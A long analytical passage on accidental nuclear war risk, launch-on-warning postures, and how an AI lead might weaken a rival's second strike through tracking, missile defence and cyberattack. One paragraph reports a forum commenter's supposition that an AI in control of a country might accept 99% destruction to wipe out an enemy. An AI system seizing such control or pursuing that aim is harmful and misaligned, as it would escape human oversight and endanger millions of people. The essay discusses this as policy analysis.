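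*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis by the US Navy lieutenant Marsh (1985), criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, and for assuming that the United States would automatically retaliate if officers took too long to resolve one. The definition of a false alarm greatly affects the count. According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD held 147 first-level conferences on possible threats in the 18 months to June 1980, but only four threat assessment conferences. Marsh was right that a person would still have to decide to retaliate. But if a warning from one kind of sensor is enough in a crisis, some first-level alarms could become serious, so there is some reason to count them. In Marsh's own model, accidental war was "not very probable" if the United States waited for two kinds of sensor to agree, which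 the thesis called launch under attack, and significantly more likely with launch on warning.

Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly risk for the United States and Russia together. They used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back through the combinations of events that could cause it, and ran it 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges. They assumed that crises occur about once in 50 years and last between 13 and 30 days. They also assumed that the time officers need to resolve a first-level alarm varies randomly around an average of y minutes, such that the share still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y).

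Under this formula, a shorter deadline leaves far more alarms unresolved. The model's typical value for y is 3.5 minutes. An American leader who launches on warning of an ICBM attack has about 20 minutes in the model, and only 0.3% of alarms would remain unresolved by then. If the warning is of submarine missiles, he has just over three minutes, and about 40% would remain unresolved.

The model's average result is a 2% chance per year that either country launches by mistake. The median is 0.9%, and the 90% range runs from 0.02% to 7%. The invented example's 0.02% is at the bottom of that range. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

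The high estimates come largely from the assumptions about leaders. Barrett and colleagues had only one case in which they thought a leader had received a serious false warning in calm times, the Norwegian rocket, and Yeltsin had not fired. From this, their method gave an average chance of one in three that the next leader would fire. For a crisis they had no cases and used an average of one in two. If Podvig is right that Yeltsin never faced the decision, the incident was less dangerous than it seemed, but the calm-time figure would rise to one in two. This is because the method counts the incident as a test that a leader passed, and without it there would be no calm-time cases left.

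Barrett and colleagues advise paying more attention to the ranges and trends than to particular numbers. Their alarm data were about 30 years old, and they assumed that Russian procedures resemble American ones. They note that 37 years without such a war would be strong evidence only against a yearly risk above 8%.

Broader estimates include other routes to nuclear war, so they are not directly comparable. Martin Hellman, an engineer, put the risk of an American-Russian nuclear war from all causes at about 1% a year. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he stresses how wide the range of possible rates is and argues that even an estimate within a factor of ten would help. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, considered crises, false alarms and conventional wars, and put the chance of nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50%, which at a constant rate is also just over 1% a year. Baum,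 de Neufville and Barrett, in *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War*, distinguish 14 scenarios, which makes it harder to overlook a route but adds more inputs that nobody can measure.

The models give better support for ranking policies than for any single estimate of the risk of a mistaken launch. That risk rises when states launch on less evidence, have less time to decide, or are in a crisis.

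### When early launch is worth the risk

A state that requires less evidence before launching is less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to launch on a false alarm. It can reduce both risks at once only with better sensors or more time. A Hudson Institute paper describes the same tension between the risk of deliberate nuclear use and the risk of accidents.

If an accidental war would be as bad as a deliberate one, early launch makes a country safer only if it prevents more deliberate attacks than it causes mistaken launches. In the invented example, it adds a 2 in 10,000 chance of a mistaken launch each year, so it would have to prevent at least one deliberate attack every 5,000 years. If early launch caused all of the risk in the median estimate by Barrett and colleagues, it would have to prevent about one every 110 years. It can't prevent more attacks than would have happened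 without it, so if the yearly chance of a disarming strike is only 1 in 10,000, a posture that adds a 2 in 10,000 chance of a mistaken launch makes the country less safe even if it deters every such strike.

Montoya and Kemp argue in War on the Rocks that early launch makes the United States more likely to fire only in cases where the alarm is false, because it would retaliate after a real attack anyway. This is a good argument for a country with submarines at sea, but not for a state whose 12 surviving missiles would all be intercepted by enemy defences, because that state could not credibly threaten to retaliate after waiting. The weaker a state's second strike, the more early launch may do to prevent a deliberate attack, and the greater the risk of a mistaken launch its government could rationally accept.

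This calculation treats the rival's behavior as fixed, but the rival also has sensors and fears being attacked. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave without a fight, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

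A rough calculation shows how such fears can build on each other. Suppose that in a crisis each government starts by seeing a 1% chance that the other will strike that day, and that every percentage point in one side's estimate adds r points to the other's. If r is less than 1, both estimates settle at 1% / (1 − r), which is 2% when r is 0.5 and 10% when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, they keep growing. A government whose estimate had reached 10% would still see a 92% chance that the satellite alarm in the earlier example was real, even if its radars detected nothing.

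When both sides plan to launch on warning, r can rise, because one side's precautions against an apparent attack can look like preparations for a real one. In 1979 and 1980 American forces started bomber engines and sent command aircraft into the air. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw such an alert might respond with their own and start a "chain reaction". According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed official replied only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Marsh discusses a model by Bereanu in which the chain is fully automatic, so that an alarm in one country launches its missiles and their launch triggers the other country's. Marsh rightly objected that people stand between the warning and the launch, although in this case those people are becoming more afraid.

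If both sides can launch on warning, each may have less reason to strike first, as Garwin hoped, but each is also exposed to the other's errors. If each state runs the hypothetical risk of 0.0002 a year, the combined risk of war by mistake is about 0.0004 a year, and a government that counts only its own false alarms will miss half of it. This total doesn't account for how each side's fears affect the other's.

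## How an AI lead could weaken a rival's second strike

States protect their retaliatory forces mainly by hardening or hiding them. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued that new technology is eroding both protections. *AI and ISR*, an essay on AI and military surveillance, extends their argument to AI. It notes that concealment has always been the cheaper protection, because weapons the enemy can't find don't need hardening.

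In June 2026, Govind Pimpale argued in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a country with a large lead in AI might be able to carry out a disarming strike by the mid-2030s. By contrast, Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI would probably not end nuclear deterrence, though it could make the nuclear balance more dangerous.

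Silos are the easiest part of a rival's force to attack, because their positions are known and missiles keep getting more accurate. In Hafemeister's formula, halving the distance by which a warhead typically misses allows a warhead one-eighth as powerful to be just as likely to destroy a silo. Lieber and Press noted in 2017 that several countries had short- and medium-range missiles accurate to about 50 metres, according to Pimpale's longer report, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. At that accuracy, a 5-kiloton warhead could destroy a hardened silo, whereas Cold War planners relied on hundreds of kilotons. Smaller explosions produce less fallout, and Pimpale thinks better guidance could cut the death toll of a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to consider one.

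No ICBM was that accurate when Lieber and Press wrote, and accuracy doesn't help against a missile that has already left its silo. Pimpale considers launch on warning the easiest obstacle for an attacker to overcome, and the one where AI matters least, because missiles from nearby submarines already leave the defender so little time to launch. Weapons whose positions the attacker doesn't know are a harder problem.

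### Finding mobile launchers

Mobile launchers are large trucks, so they are much easier to detect than submarines. American satellites, aircraft and communications intercepts probably already collect more data than human analysts can examine. Winter-Levy thinks AI is well suited to searching this data, especially since China parades its launchers through Beijing and their appearance is well known. Pimpale adds that commercial radar satellites can already image moving trucks, even through cloud. These satellites pass over a given area about every 30 minutes, but a larger constellation could watch it continuously. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of such a system in 2028.

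Frequent observations narrow down where a mobile launcher could be. Half an hour after it was last seen, a launcher that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere in an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. After three minutes, the area is a hundred times smaller. In most public models the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so better tracking greatly reduces the number of warheads needed. But the area keeps growing while the attacking missile is in flight, because the launcher can keep moving.

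A state can cheaply make its launchers harder to find. Lalwani and Pimpale both draw on a 2025 paper by Thomas MacDonald. Launchers can shelter while satellites pass overhead, use mountain roads, or drive under netting that blocks radar. Decoys would give the attacker many more vehicles to track and strike. Pimpale accepts that a state could adopt such measures within a few months. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), the Chinese physicist Li Bin doubted that the radar satellites in an earlier American plan could persistently follow China's DF-31 launchers. But he didn't think the launchers were sure to survive, because the United States had so many warheads.

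Pimpale replies that better sensors would force the defender to hide its launchers in increasingly elaborate shelters, and eventually in tunnel networks like those the United States considered for the MX missile. This would cost the defender a lot of money, but the missiles might stay hidden.

A bigger weakness is that Russia and China keep most of their launchers in garrisons in peacetime. A surprise attack could destroy them there even without AI. Either country could reduce this danger by keeping more launchers in the field, if it accepted the expense and the greater risk of accidents.

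### Tracking submarines

Pimpale suggests an attacker could find submarines by combining better sonar processing, satellites that detect traces near the surface, and underwater drones that follow a submarine once it has been located. He concedes that no country today could plausibly find all of another's submarines, and that none of these methods would be enough alone. Others are more confident. An article from City St George's, a university in London, describes how undersea internet cables could act as enormous microphones while cheap uncrewed vessels carried sensors across the ocean. Asia Times reports a prediction that such developments could make the oceans transparent in the mid-2030s.

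Most specialists who have examined the technologies in detail doubt that they will threaten missile submarines. Eli Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, studied quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, would improve detection, and then only gradually. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) concluded that new technologies are more likely to protect these submarines than to threaten them over an extended period.

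The main difficulty in finding submarines is physical. Seawater blocks nearly all radar and radio waves. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the ocean distorts it and shipping adds noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. A navy can also broadcast recordings of its submarines as decoys, or sabotage sensors placed in waters it patrols. The attacker would also have to find every submarine at the same time, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

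In one worrying precedent, the United States was often good at tracking Soviet missile submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, when they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Pimpale quotes an American fleet commander of the mid-1980s who felt "very comfortable" that he could do something serious to the submarines at short notice. Winter-Levy doesn't think the United States was ever close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union, but he accepts that slow Soviet adaptation gave the United States an advantage for a time. The United States has probably lost that advantage. In 2018 a retired naval intelligence officer doubted that it could reliably find even Chinese submarines, which are noisier than Russian ones, in a crisis.

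### Intercepting what survives

If an attacker had a good missile defence, the other routes would not have to work as well, because it could intercept some of the weapons that survived its first strike. American national missile defence has only 44 interceptors, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of success. With four interceptors assigned to each warhead, the system could engage 11 warheads. It would have about a 63% chance of stopping all 11 if interceptor failures were independent, but a single surviving submarine could fire many more warheads than that.

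Golden Dome, the programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is meant to provide a much larger defence. Pimpale writes that, as part of it, the United States is pursuing space-based interceptors that could hit missiles soon after launch. The idea resembles Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s plan abandoned because of its cost. In late 2025 Winter-Levy cited an estimate that Golden Dome could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's ICBMs but certainly not Russia's. Golden Dome is good evidence of American ambition, but the existing 44 interceptors are a better guide to what an attacker could count on now.

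AI could help a defence predict a missile's path and distinguish warheads from decoys, and it might help engineers design lighter interceptors. But it would need reliable data on how a rival's decoys look in flight, and the rival has a strong incentive to hide or falsify that data. Winter-Levy, who cites the physicist Laura Grego's work on the competition between missiles and defences, thinks the side firing the missiles has large advantages. It can add decoys more cheaply than the other side can add interceptors, fire many missiles at once, or attack from an unexpected direction. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is developing.

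Pimpale thinks a defence might cope with a few dozen warheads left after a first strike, though he does not expect AI to make it possible to stop a full Russian attack. He imagines about 100,000 space-based interceptors costing roughly $20 billion, or about $200,000 each. Whether that price is possible depends on his wider argument about the cost of engineering.

### Disrupting command networks

An attacker that could delay a launch order might not need to destroy the weapons. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that nuclear weapons are simple and not connected to networks, so nobody can hack them directly. The systems that carry launch orders may be more vulnerable. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. He thinks an attack might at least give the attacker time to find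 and destroy other weapons.

AI has become much better at exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because of a leap in its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Pimpale cites Mythos as a sign that AI could help an attacker confuse or delay a launch-on-warning system, though he thinks an outright hack is unlikely.

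Defenders can use the same tools. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, and a nuclear state would presumably use similar tools to secure its command network. Nuclear command networks also have several independent parts, some of which barely use digital technology. An attacker would probably have to stay inside a network undetected for a long time, and discovery might convince the rival that a nuclear attack was coming.

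Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. Russia's Perimeter system addresses the same problem differently. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground and might survive even a direct nuclear hit.

### Could AI make it affordable?

Pimpale's case depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to neutralise each weapon the other side adds. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. He expects AI to automate most of the intellectual work in military engineering and cut costs about tenfold. Only the country with the lead in AI would benefit. If its interceptors cost $100,000 while its rival's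 missiles still cost $1 million, it could afford to keep building them.

That example assumes a hundredfold fall in the price of an interceptor. A tenfold fall would bring the price to $1 million, the same as the missile's, and the rival could still add cheap decoys. The ratio also covers only new weapons. The leading country would first have to pay for a way to neutralise the arsenal its rival already has.

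Pimpale examined the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spent 28–48% of their money on research and development, 21–22% on administration and sales, and the remaining 31–51% on building products and providing services. If AI made research, development, administration and sales free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To cut total costs tenfold, AI would also have to eliminate between two-thirds and four-fifths of the cost of building products and providing services.

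Some of this may be possible, because the price of components includes engineering work. Pimpale gives the example of a star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation. It can cost over $100,000 even though its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. But a factory making 100,000 interceptors would probably spend a smaller share on research than these two companies do, so AI could save less.

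Pimpale himself regards mass production as the main technical uncertainty. Much manufacturing knowledge exists only in the heads of experienced workers, so AI is hard to train on it. Testing is another limit, since engineers still have to build and fly a new interceptor however quickly AI designs it. AI has progressed faster on software than he assumed. He expected AI systems to complete multi-day tasks on their own in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 the best ones often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This faster progress makes factories and test ranges more likely to be the bottleneck.

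Cheaper parts would not necessarily make a strike reliable. Buying more interceptors helps if they fail for unrelated reasons, but a decoy that defeats one will probably defeat others of the same design. The attacker would also have to coordinate submarines, missiles and cyber operations over months of preparation. If the rival noticed the preparations, it could disperse its launchers and send more submarines to sea. Pimpale calls coordination by far the biggest uncertainty in overcoming launch on warning.

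### A strike nobody can rehearse

An attacker can test its satellites on its own trucks and its interceptors on its own missiles, but it can't test the whole plan against a rival's real forces. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to trust that the system had identified every decoy, then fire hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons on that basis.

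Even a small chance of missing each launcher adds up quickly in such a plan. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 hidden launchers would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all, if the outcomes were independent. At 95% for each launcher, the chance would be less than 1%, and five would survive on average.

80,000 Hours' summary of the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026) argues that a rival could still inflict vast damage after a strike that was 95% effective. Five per cent of China's roughly 600 warheads is about 30. If China could fire all of these, and the United States divided its 44 interceptors among them as evenly as possible, about ten would get through.

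The prospect of ten nuclear explosions in retaliation should be an overwhelming deterrent to a surprise attack in peacetime. In a severe crisis, a leader who believes that nuclear war is coming anyway might still be tempted to strike first to limit the damage, even with a disarming capability that would be useless in quiet times. Supporters of damage limitation think there is a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think that partial success means little, because even 10% of a large arsenal would be devastating. He regards how much damage is acceptable as a political question rather than a technical one.

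### Why speed matters most

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI gives one side an advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. The table compares the four routes. Its times are mostly Pimpale's estimates for a country that already has a large enough AI lead. The entries on decoys and on what a rival would notice are rougher judgements.

| Route | Time to build | Time for the rival to respond | Would the rival notice? |
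|---|---|---|---|
| Finding mobile launchers | Possible with existing technology; first American satellite due in 2028 | Months, using netting and decoys | It would see new satellites, but probably not better analysis |
| Tracking submarines | 2–4 years | 5–7 years for new submarines; less for decoys or new patrol routes | It would see large sensor networks, but probably not better sonar processing |
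| Intercepting missiles | 3–5 years | Years for more missiles; less for decoys | Yes |
| Disrupting command networks | Unknown | Unknown | Only if it found the intrusion |

On these figures, a rival that recognised the danger could protect its mobile launchers before an attacker finished a new tracking system. Submarines are more worrying, because replacing them takes longer than building sensors to find them might. Missile defence would be slow to build and impossible to hide, so a sudden, secret advance in AI would probably leave the attacker unable to stop the missiles that survived its first strike.

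The order in which these capabilities arrive could change that. A country might spend years openly building a large missile defence against North Korea, then make a rapid and hidden advance in tracking. Its rivals would have foreseen only the missile defence. Russia and China therefore have reason to worry about Golden Dome even if it could never stop their full arsenals.

Slow progress in AI would give rivals time to respond in ways that don't require matching the leader's AI. Fetter and Sankaran's *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024) notes that technologies that help find nuclear forces could also help protect them, for example by improving deception, communications and attack warning. States can also build more weapons, which FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) identifies as one way to offset better tracking.

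*AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate. America's new Columbia-class submarines would face sensors that their designers had not expected within the ships' service lives. Forecasts such as Sanchez's, which look decades ahead, are less reassuring if decades of research could happen in a few years. But research can't change how seawater absorbs radio waves, and some of the new discoveries would help submarines hide.

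Pimpale put the American lead over China in AI at about seven months, much shorter than any of the construction times in the table. Unless the gap widened, China would have comparable AI long before the United States finished building. Pimpale thinks the gap could widen if laboratories became more secretive and AI began to speed up its own development. Russia is more exposed because it has no leading AI industry and would probably have to rely on models several years behind the best.

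Winter-Levy expects governments to take much longer to change military doctrine, test systems and persuade leaders than AI developers take to make the breakthrough itself. This would slow the attacker, but a rival's government could be just as slow to recognise the danger and pay for countermeasures.

### When a rival believes it is vulnerable

Leaders would want to be very confident that a disarming strike would work before ordering it, but much lower odds would alarm the target. Few leaders would order a strike with a 60% chance of success, for example, yet a rival that learned of the estimate would be badly frightened. AI could therefore undermine a state's confidence in its second strike long before anyone could destroy its retaliatory forces, and this might lead the state to prepare to launch sooner.

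Rivals may also overestimate what AI can do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how new technologies often go through a period of hype, when people overestimate them. For example, Asia Times reports that analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, described Chinese articles claiming that a new detection system could reduce the survival of enemy submarines to 5%. The analysts cautioned that this would require many connected layers of sensors and probably a great deal of data on the submarines. Mike Horowitz (2026) discussed China's "Transparent Oceans" programme in testimony to an American commission, but warned that public information was too limited for firm conclusions. A planner responsible for American submarines can't simply ignore the 5% figure, even if it is probably wrong.

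Real vulnerability can also go unnoticed. A state would see a rival fill the ocean with sensors, but might never learn that the rival had become much better at analysing data it already collected. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, contrasts this with the first Soviet atomic test, which American and British aircraft detected by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Nothing similar would reveal an advance in AI. The institute expects any lead in finding hidden forces to be short-lived and hard to judge at the time. This might make an attacker more cautious, but it would also make a worried rival harder to reassure. To prove that its AI could not find the rival's submarines, a government would have to reveal how it searches for them, and the rival might still suspect it of hiding its best methods.

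## Whether rivals would answer with hair-trigger postures

A large lead in AI could make accidental war more likely even if the leading country never planned a disarming strike. The argument for this has four steps:

1. The leading country gains some ability to limit the damage a rival's nuclear weapons can do, or seems to gain it.
2. The rival begins to doubt that it could retaliate.
3. It prepares to launch sooner, which leaves its leaders less time to decide.
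4. A false alarm becomes more likely to end in a launch.

Pimpale thinks rivals would have reason to shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning even before the leading country finished building its satellites and interceptors.

The argument predates today's AI. RAND held three workshops for nuclear specialists and AI researchers in 2017. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, concluded that an AI system for tracking missile launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". In the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*, Geist said that people who expect to lose if they hesitate may have "itchier trigger fingers". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that states moving towards hair-trigger alert would have to take seriously increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack.

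### How a lead turns into doubt

A rival may not believe that the leading country's intentions are limited. Geist and Lohn point out that the United States wants to be able to find the mobile launchers of minor nuclear powers, while Russia and China fear that the same technology could later be used to find theirs. This fear has some historical grounds. In the late 1980s, American researchers on the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for attacking Soviet mobile missiles with B-2 bombers.

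Geist and Lohn also suggest that a capability that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that fully works. A state that expected to lose most of its missiles could save them by launching early, whereas it would have little reason to hurry if it knew it could save nothing.

RAND modelled how many warheads an attacker would need to cover a launcher that kept moving while they were in flight. If the warheads came from a submarine ten minutes' flight away, the attacker would need three of the large Trident warheads or five of the smaller ones. One or two accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby could be enough, and if the flight lasted only a few minutes, conventional weapons might be too. An attacker would therefore want to station weapons close to the launchers, where the rival would probably notice them. Geist and Lohn think this deployment could convince the rival that it must use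 its missiles or lose them.

Rivals wouldn't necessarily lose confidence in their second strike, though. At one of the workshops, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could find a rival's launchers. Another group, which included an expert on AI-generated fakes, disagreed because an opponent can fool most learning systems. A state that trusted its own deception would have less reason to adopt launch on warning. But it couldn't test its decoys on the leader's real tracking system, so cautious planners would probably discount them.

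*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) notes that governments can count ships and missiles but have no comparable way to measure a rival's AI. In the 1950s, Americans wrongly feared that they had fallen behind the Soviet Union in bombers and then in missiles, and mistakes about AI could easily be larger.

### What frightened states have done

American experience partly supports the prediction that states plan for faster launches when they doubt their second strike. Fear for its silos alone led the United States to adopt an early-launch option, but only in 1979, nearly a decade after the first serious worries about Minuteman.

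Soviet practice fits less well. If Podvig is right, Soviet leaders responded to more accurate American missiles mainly by building forces that could survive an attack or be launched during one. Their clearest step to shorten the decision itself was developing the link that bypassed the General Staff, which they did when they feared an attack on the leadership. Fear of losing its leaders may therefore push a state to speed up its launch decision more strongly than fear of losing its missiles.

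Geist and Lohn describe a more recent Russian case that fits the argument well. Around 2000, Moscow expected its mobile missiles to survive an attack and planned to scrap the large silo-based missiles it had inherited. It seems to have changed its mind because it feared the United States could find the mobile missiles. Russia began developing the Sarmat, a heavy silo-based missile with several warheads, and moved towards launching during an attack rather than after it.

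This is the closest thing to direct evidence that better tracking leads to early launch, but it is open to doubt. Dvorkin, the retired Russian general, describes Russia and the United States as having continued to plan for launch on warning, not as having started in response to tracking. Russia also meant to protect the Sarmat silos with Mozyr, a system that would make attacking warheads explode a short distance away. A state sure of launching in time would have less use for such a system. The Poseidon torpedo, which Russian television revealed in 2015 under the name Status-6, needs no quick decision. At about 100 kilometres an hour, it would take days to cross an ocean.

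China is also only a partial example of a rival answering with a hair-trigger posture. It is adopting launch on warning alongside its mobile missiles and submarines, and it apparently decided to build a larger force before its researchers began to worry about AI.

All three countries prepared to launch faster when they feared for their missiles, but none relied on that alone. All three also had large missiles in silos, the weapons that benefit most from early launch. Britain, by contrast, keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines and has no silo-based missiles to save. But the three countries had many years to adapt. If AI eroded a country's second strike within two or three years, its government might not have time to build anything new, and changing its launch procedures would be one of the few remedies ready soon enough.

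### Which threats early launch would answer

Early launch protects against some uses of AI much better than others.

| What the leading country improves | Would early launch help? | What might help more |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking of mobile launchers | Yes, if crews can fire before the attack arrives | Decoys, shelters, more launchers on patrol |
| Missile defence | Partly: more missiles arrive, but a large enough defence could stop them too | More warheads, decoys, torpedoes and other weapons that avoid the defence |
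| Tracking of submarines | Little: an attack at sea may give no warning | Quieter submarines, decoys, sabotage of sensors |
| Its own ability to recover from retaliation | Little: more missiles may not do enough lasting harm | Aiming at whatever the leading country can't replace |
| Attacks on warning sensors or command | No: the alarm or the order doesn't arrive | Reserve command posts, predelegation, automation |

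Launching on warning may not protect mobile missiles whose launchers a rival can track. It would save them from ICBMs, but perhaps not from cruise missiles or missiles fired by submarines close to the coast. Those weapons are the best suited to destroying tracked launchers, and they would arrive within minutes, before most leaders could decide whether to launch.

Launch on warning can't protect a submarine that an underwater drone has been following, because satellites would detect no incoming missile. But a state that lost confidence in its submarines might put its silo-based missiles on hair-trigger alert to compensate.

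A commenter on the forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggested that an AI in control of a country might accept 99% destruction if its enemy were wiped out, because AI infrastructure can be spread out and its operators can quickly restore lost systems from backups. The essay's author replied that a government that cares about its citizens is much easier to deter, but worried that leaders might care less about civilians once machines did most of the work. For now, retaliation would kill millions of people, so the possibility of leaders who are harder to deter gives a state little reason to change its posture.

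The essay also describes how the leading country might use its economic and conventional military superiority to press a rival for one small concession after another, weakening it without attacking. Launch on warning is useless against this because there is no launch to detect.

Damage to the command system is the most dangerous case in the table, because the obvious remedies remove people from the decision. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) considers a small attack on the Pentagon, Strategic Command's base near Omaha and similar targets. With only a few minutes' warning, senior officials couldn't escape or order retaliation. An attacker might use an orbiting nuclear weapon disguised as a satellite. The United States, China and Russia made 303 space launches in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020, so one more might attract little attention.

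A state that feared such an attack might give subordinates authority to launch, or build a machine to do it. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Their earlier survey experiments suggested that automated threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. This reduced control also raises the risk of a mistaken launch.

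AI Frontiers argues that no leader would hand a nuclear decision to a machine, because politicians trust their own judgement and autocrats are even less willing than democratic leaders to share power. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces found none that concerned nuclear decisions. The argument is convincing for a leader who expects to be alive when the decision comes, but less so for one who expects to die in the first minutes of a war and wants to be sure of revenge. Soviet leaders discussed automatic retaliation and didn't adopt it, but North Korea has since written it into law.

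### Larger forces, time and sabotage

Pimpale expects a threatened state to consider building more silos, submarines and mobile launchers, and thinks this would work for a while. It would become a losing strategy if AI made it cheaper for the leader to counter these additions than for the threatened state to build them. Until then, adding warheads and decoys remains a good response for a state that can afford them.

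*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats existing arsenals mainly as a way to gain time to build better ones. The usefulness of that time varies by state. China has its own AI industry and could use the time to improve its forces. Russia has far more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its position might keep getting worse however much time it gained. Smaller nuclear powers have fewer weapons and depend more on other states, as North Korea depends on China for coal and food.

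The resources of China, Russia and North Korea suggest that they would approach early launch differently. China could use it as a stopgap. Russia might have to keep it indefinitely because it would have nothing better on the way. North Korea lacks the sensors to launch on warning and would be more likely to turn to predelegation or automation. These are inferences, not forecasts of what each country's leaders would choose.

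A rival could also attack the AI project that threatens it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will sabotage any AI project that threatens to give one country lasting dominance. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think it already exists. A rival might begin by spying, then have insiders or hackers quietly spoil an AI model's training. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power or cooling, or even bomb the building. Burying data centres would be a poor defence, because construction could take three to five times as long and the projects would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

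If sabotage slowed the leader enough, the rival would have less reason to put its missiles on a hair trigger. Pimpale agrees that sabotage is an option but thinks it works only early, before the leader has trained capable enough systems. Sabotage also doesn't affect satellites and interceptors that the leader has already built. Attacking the sensors directly, as participants in the third RAND workshop suggested, would address that problem better.

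Sabotage carries its own nuclear risk. A cyberattack on a power station beside a data centre could look like the start of a wider attack, particularly if military computers lost power too. The leading country might raise its nuclear alert, and the rival's sensors would detect the preparations. Sabotage is also probably less automatic than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. They mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

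### If China took the lead

Most writing on this subject assumes that the United States leads in AI. If China led instead, the United States would at first have less reason to fear for its missiles. China has about 600 warheads, and attacking all 400 American silos with two warheads each would take 800. China would also have very few warheads to spare for bombarding areas of ocean where submarines might be. To threaten American forces, it would therefore need more than a lead in AI. It would also need a larger arsenal or ways to destroy submarines without nuclear weapons. It may soon have the larger arsenal if the Pentagon's forecast for 2030 is right.

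American planners would probably worry most about their submarines and about decapitation. The United States has no mobile missile launchers as a backup, but it already has the satellites, the trained crews and a launch option in its war plan, so it could shift to relying on early launch faster than almost any other country. A president could make this shift without building anything or announcing a change, and China might find out only from signs of higher readiness.

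Other countries would respond too. India sees China as a rival, Pakistan sees India as a rival, and both have much smaller arsenals than the United States. Geist and Lohn warn that theories of stability between two superpowers apply poorly to a world with several nuclear rivals. A Chinese capability aimed at American submarines could frighten India more than it frightens the United States, and Indian countermeasures could then frighten Pakistan.

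### Do insecure states take more risks with AI?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked in the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, hypothesizes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the less confident a state is in its second strike, the more likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways in its nuclear forces. AI offers speed and endurance but may be unreliable. A vulnerable state may think that risk worth taking, while a state that is sure it can retaliate doesn't need to take it.

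Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does. He also cites Russian interest in uncrewed, nuclear-armed bombers and submarines. The United States rejected the idea for its new B-21 bomber, and in 2016 the general in charge of its bombers said he liked having a "man in the loop".

Horowitz says there is not enough evidence to test the hypothesis that vulnerability leads states to automate their nuclear forces. His article also offers a competing explanation for some of the examples, which is that autocrats often distrust their soldiers and may want machines that can't disobey or join a coup. North Korea is both vulnerable and autocratic, so we can't tell from its choices which motive matters more. A vulnerable democracy that automated its forces would be better evidence for the hypothesis, but only nine countries have nuclear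 weapons. Russia fits the hypothesis poorly because its arsenal is so large, and Horowitz attributes its interest in automation to its conventional weakness instead.

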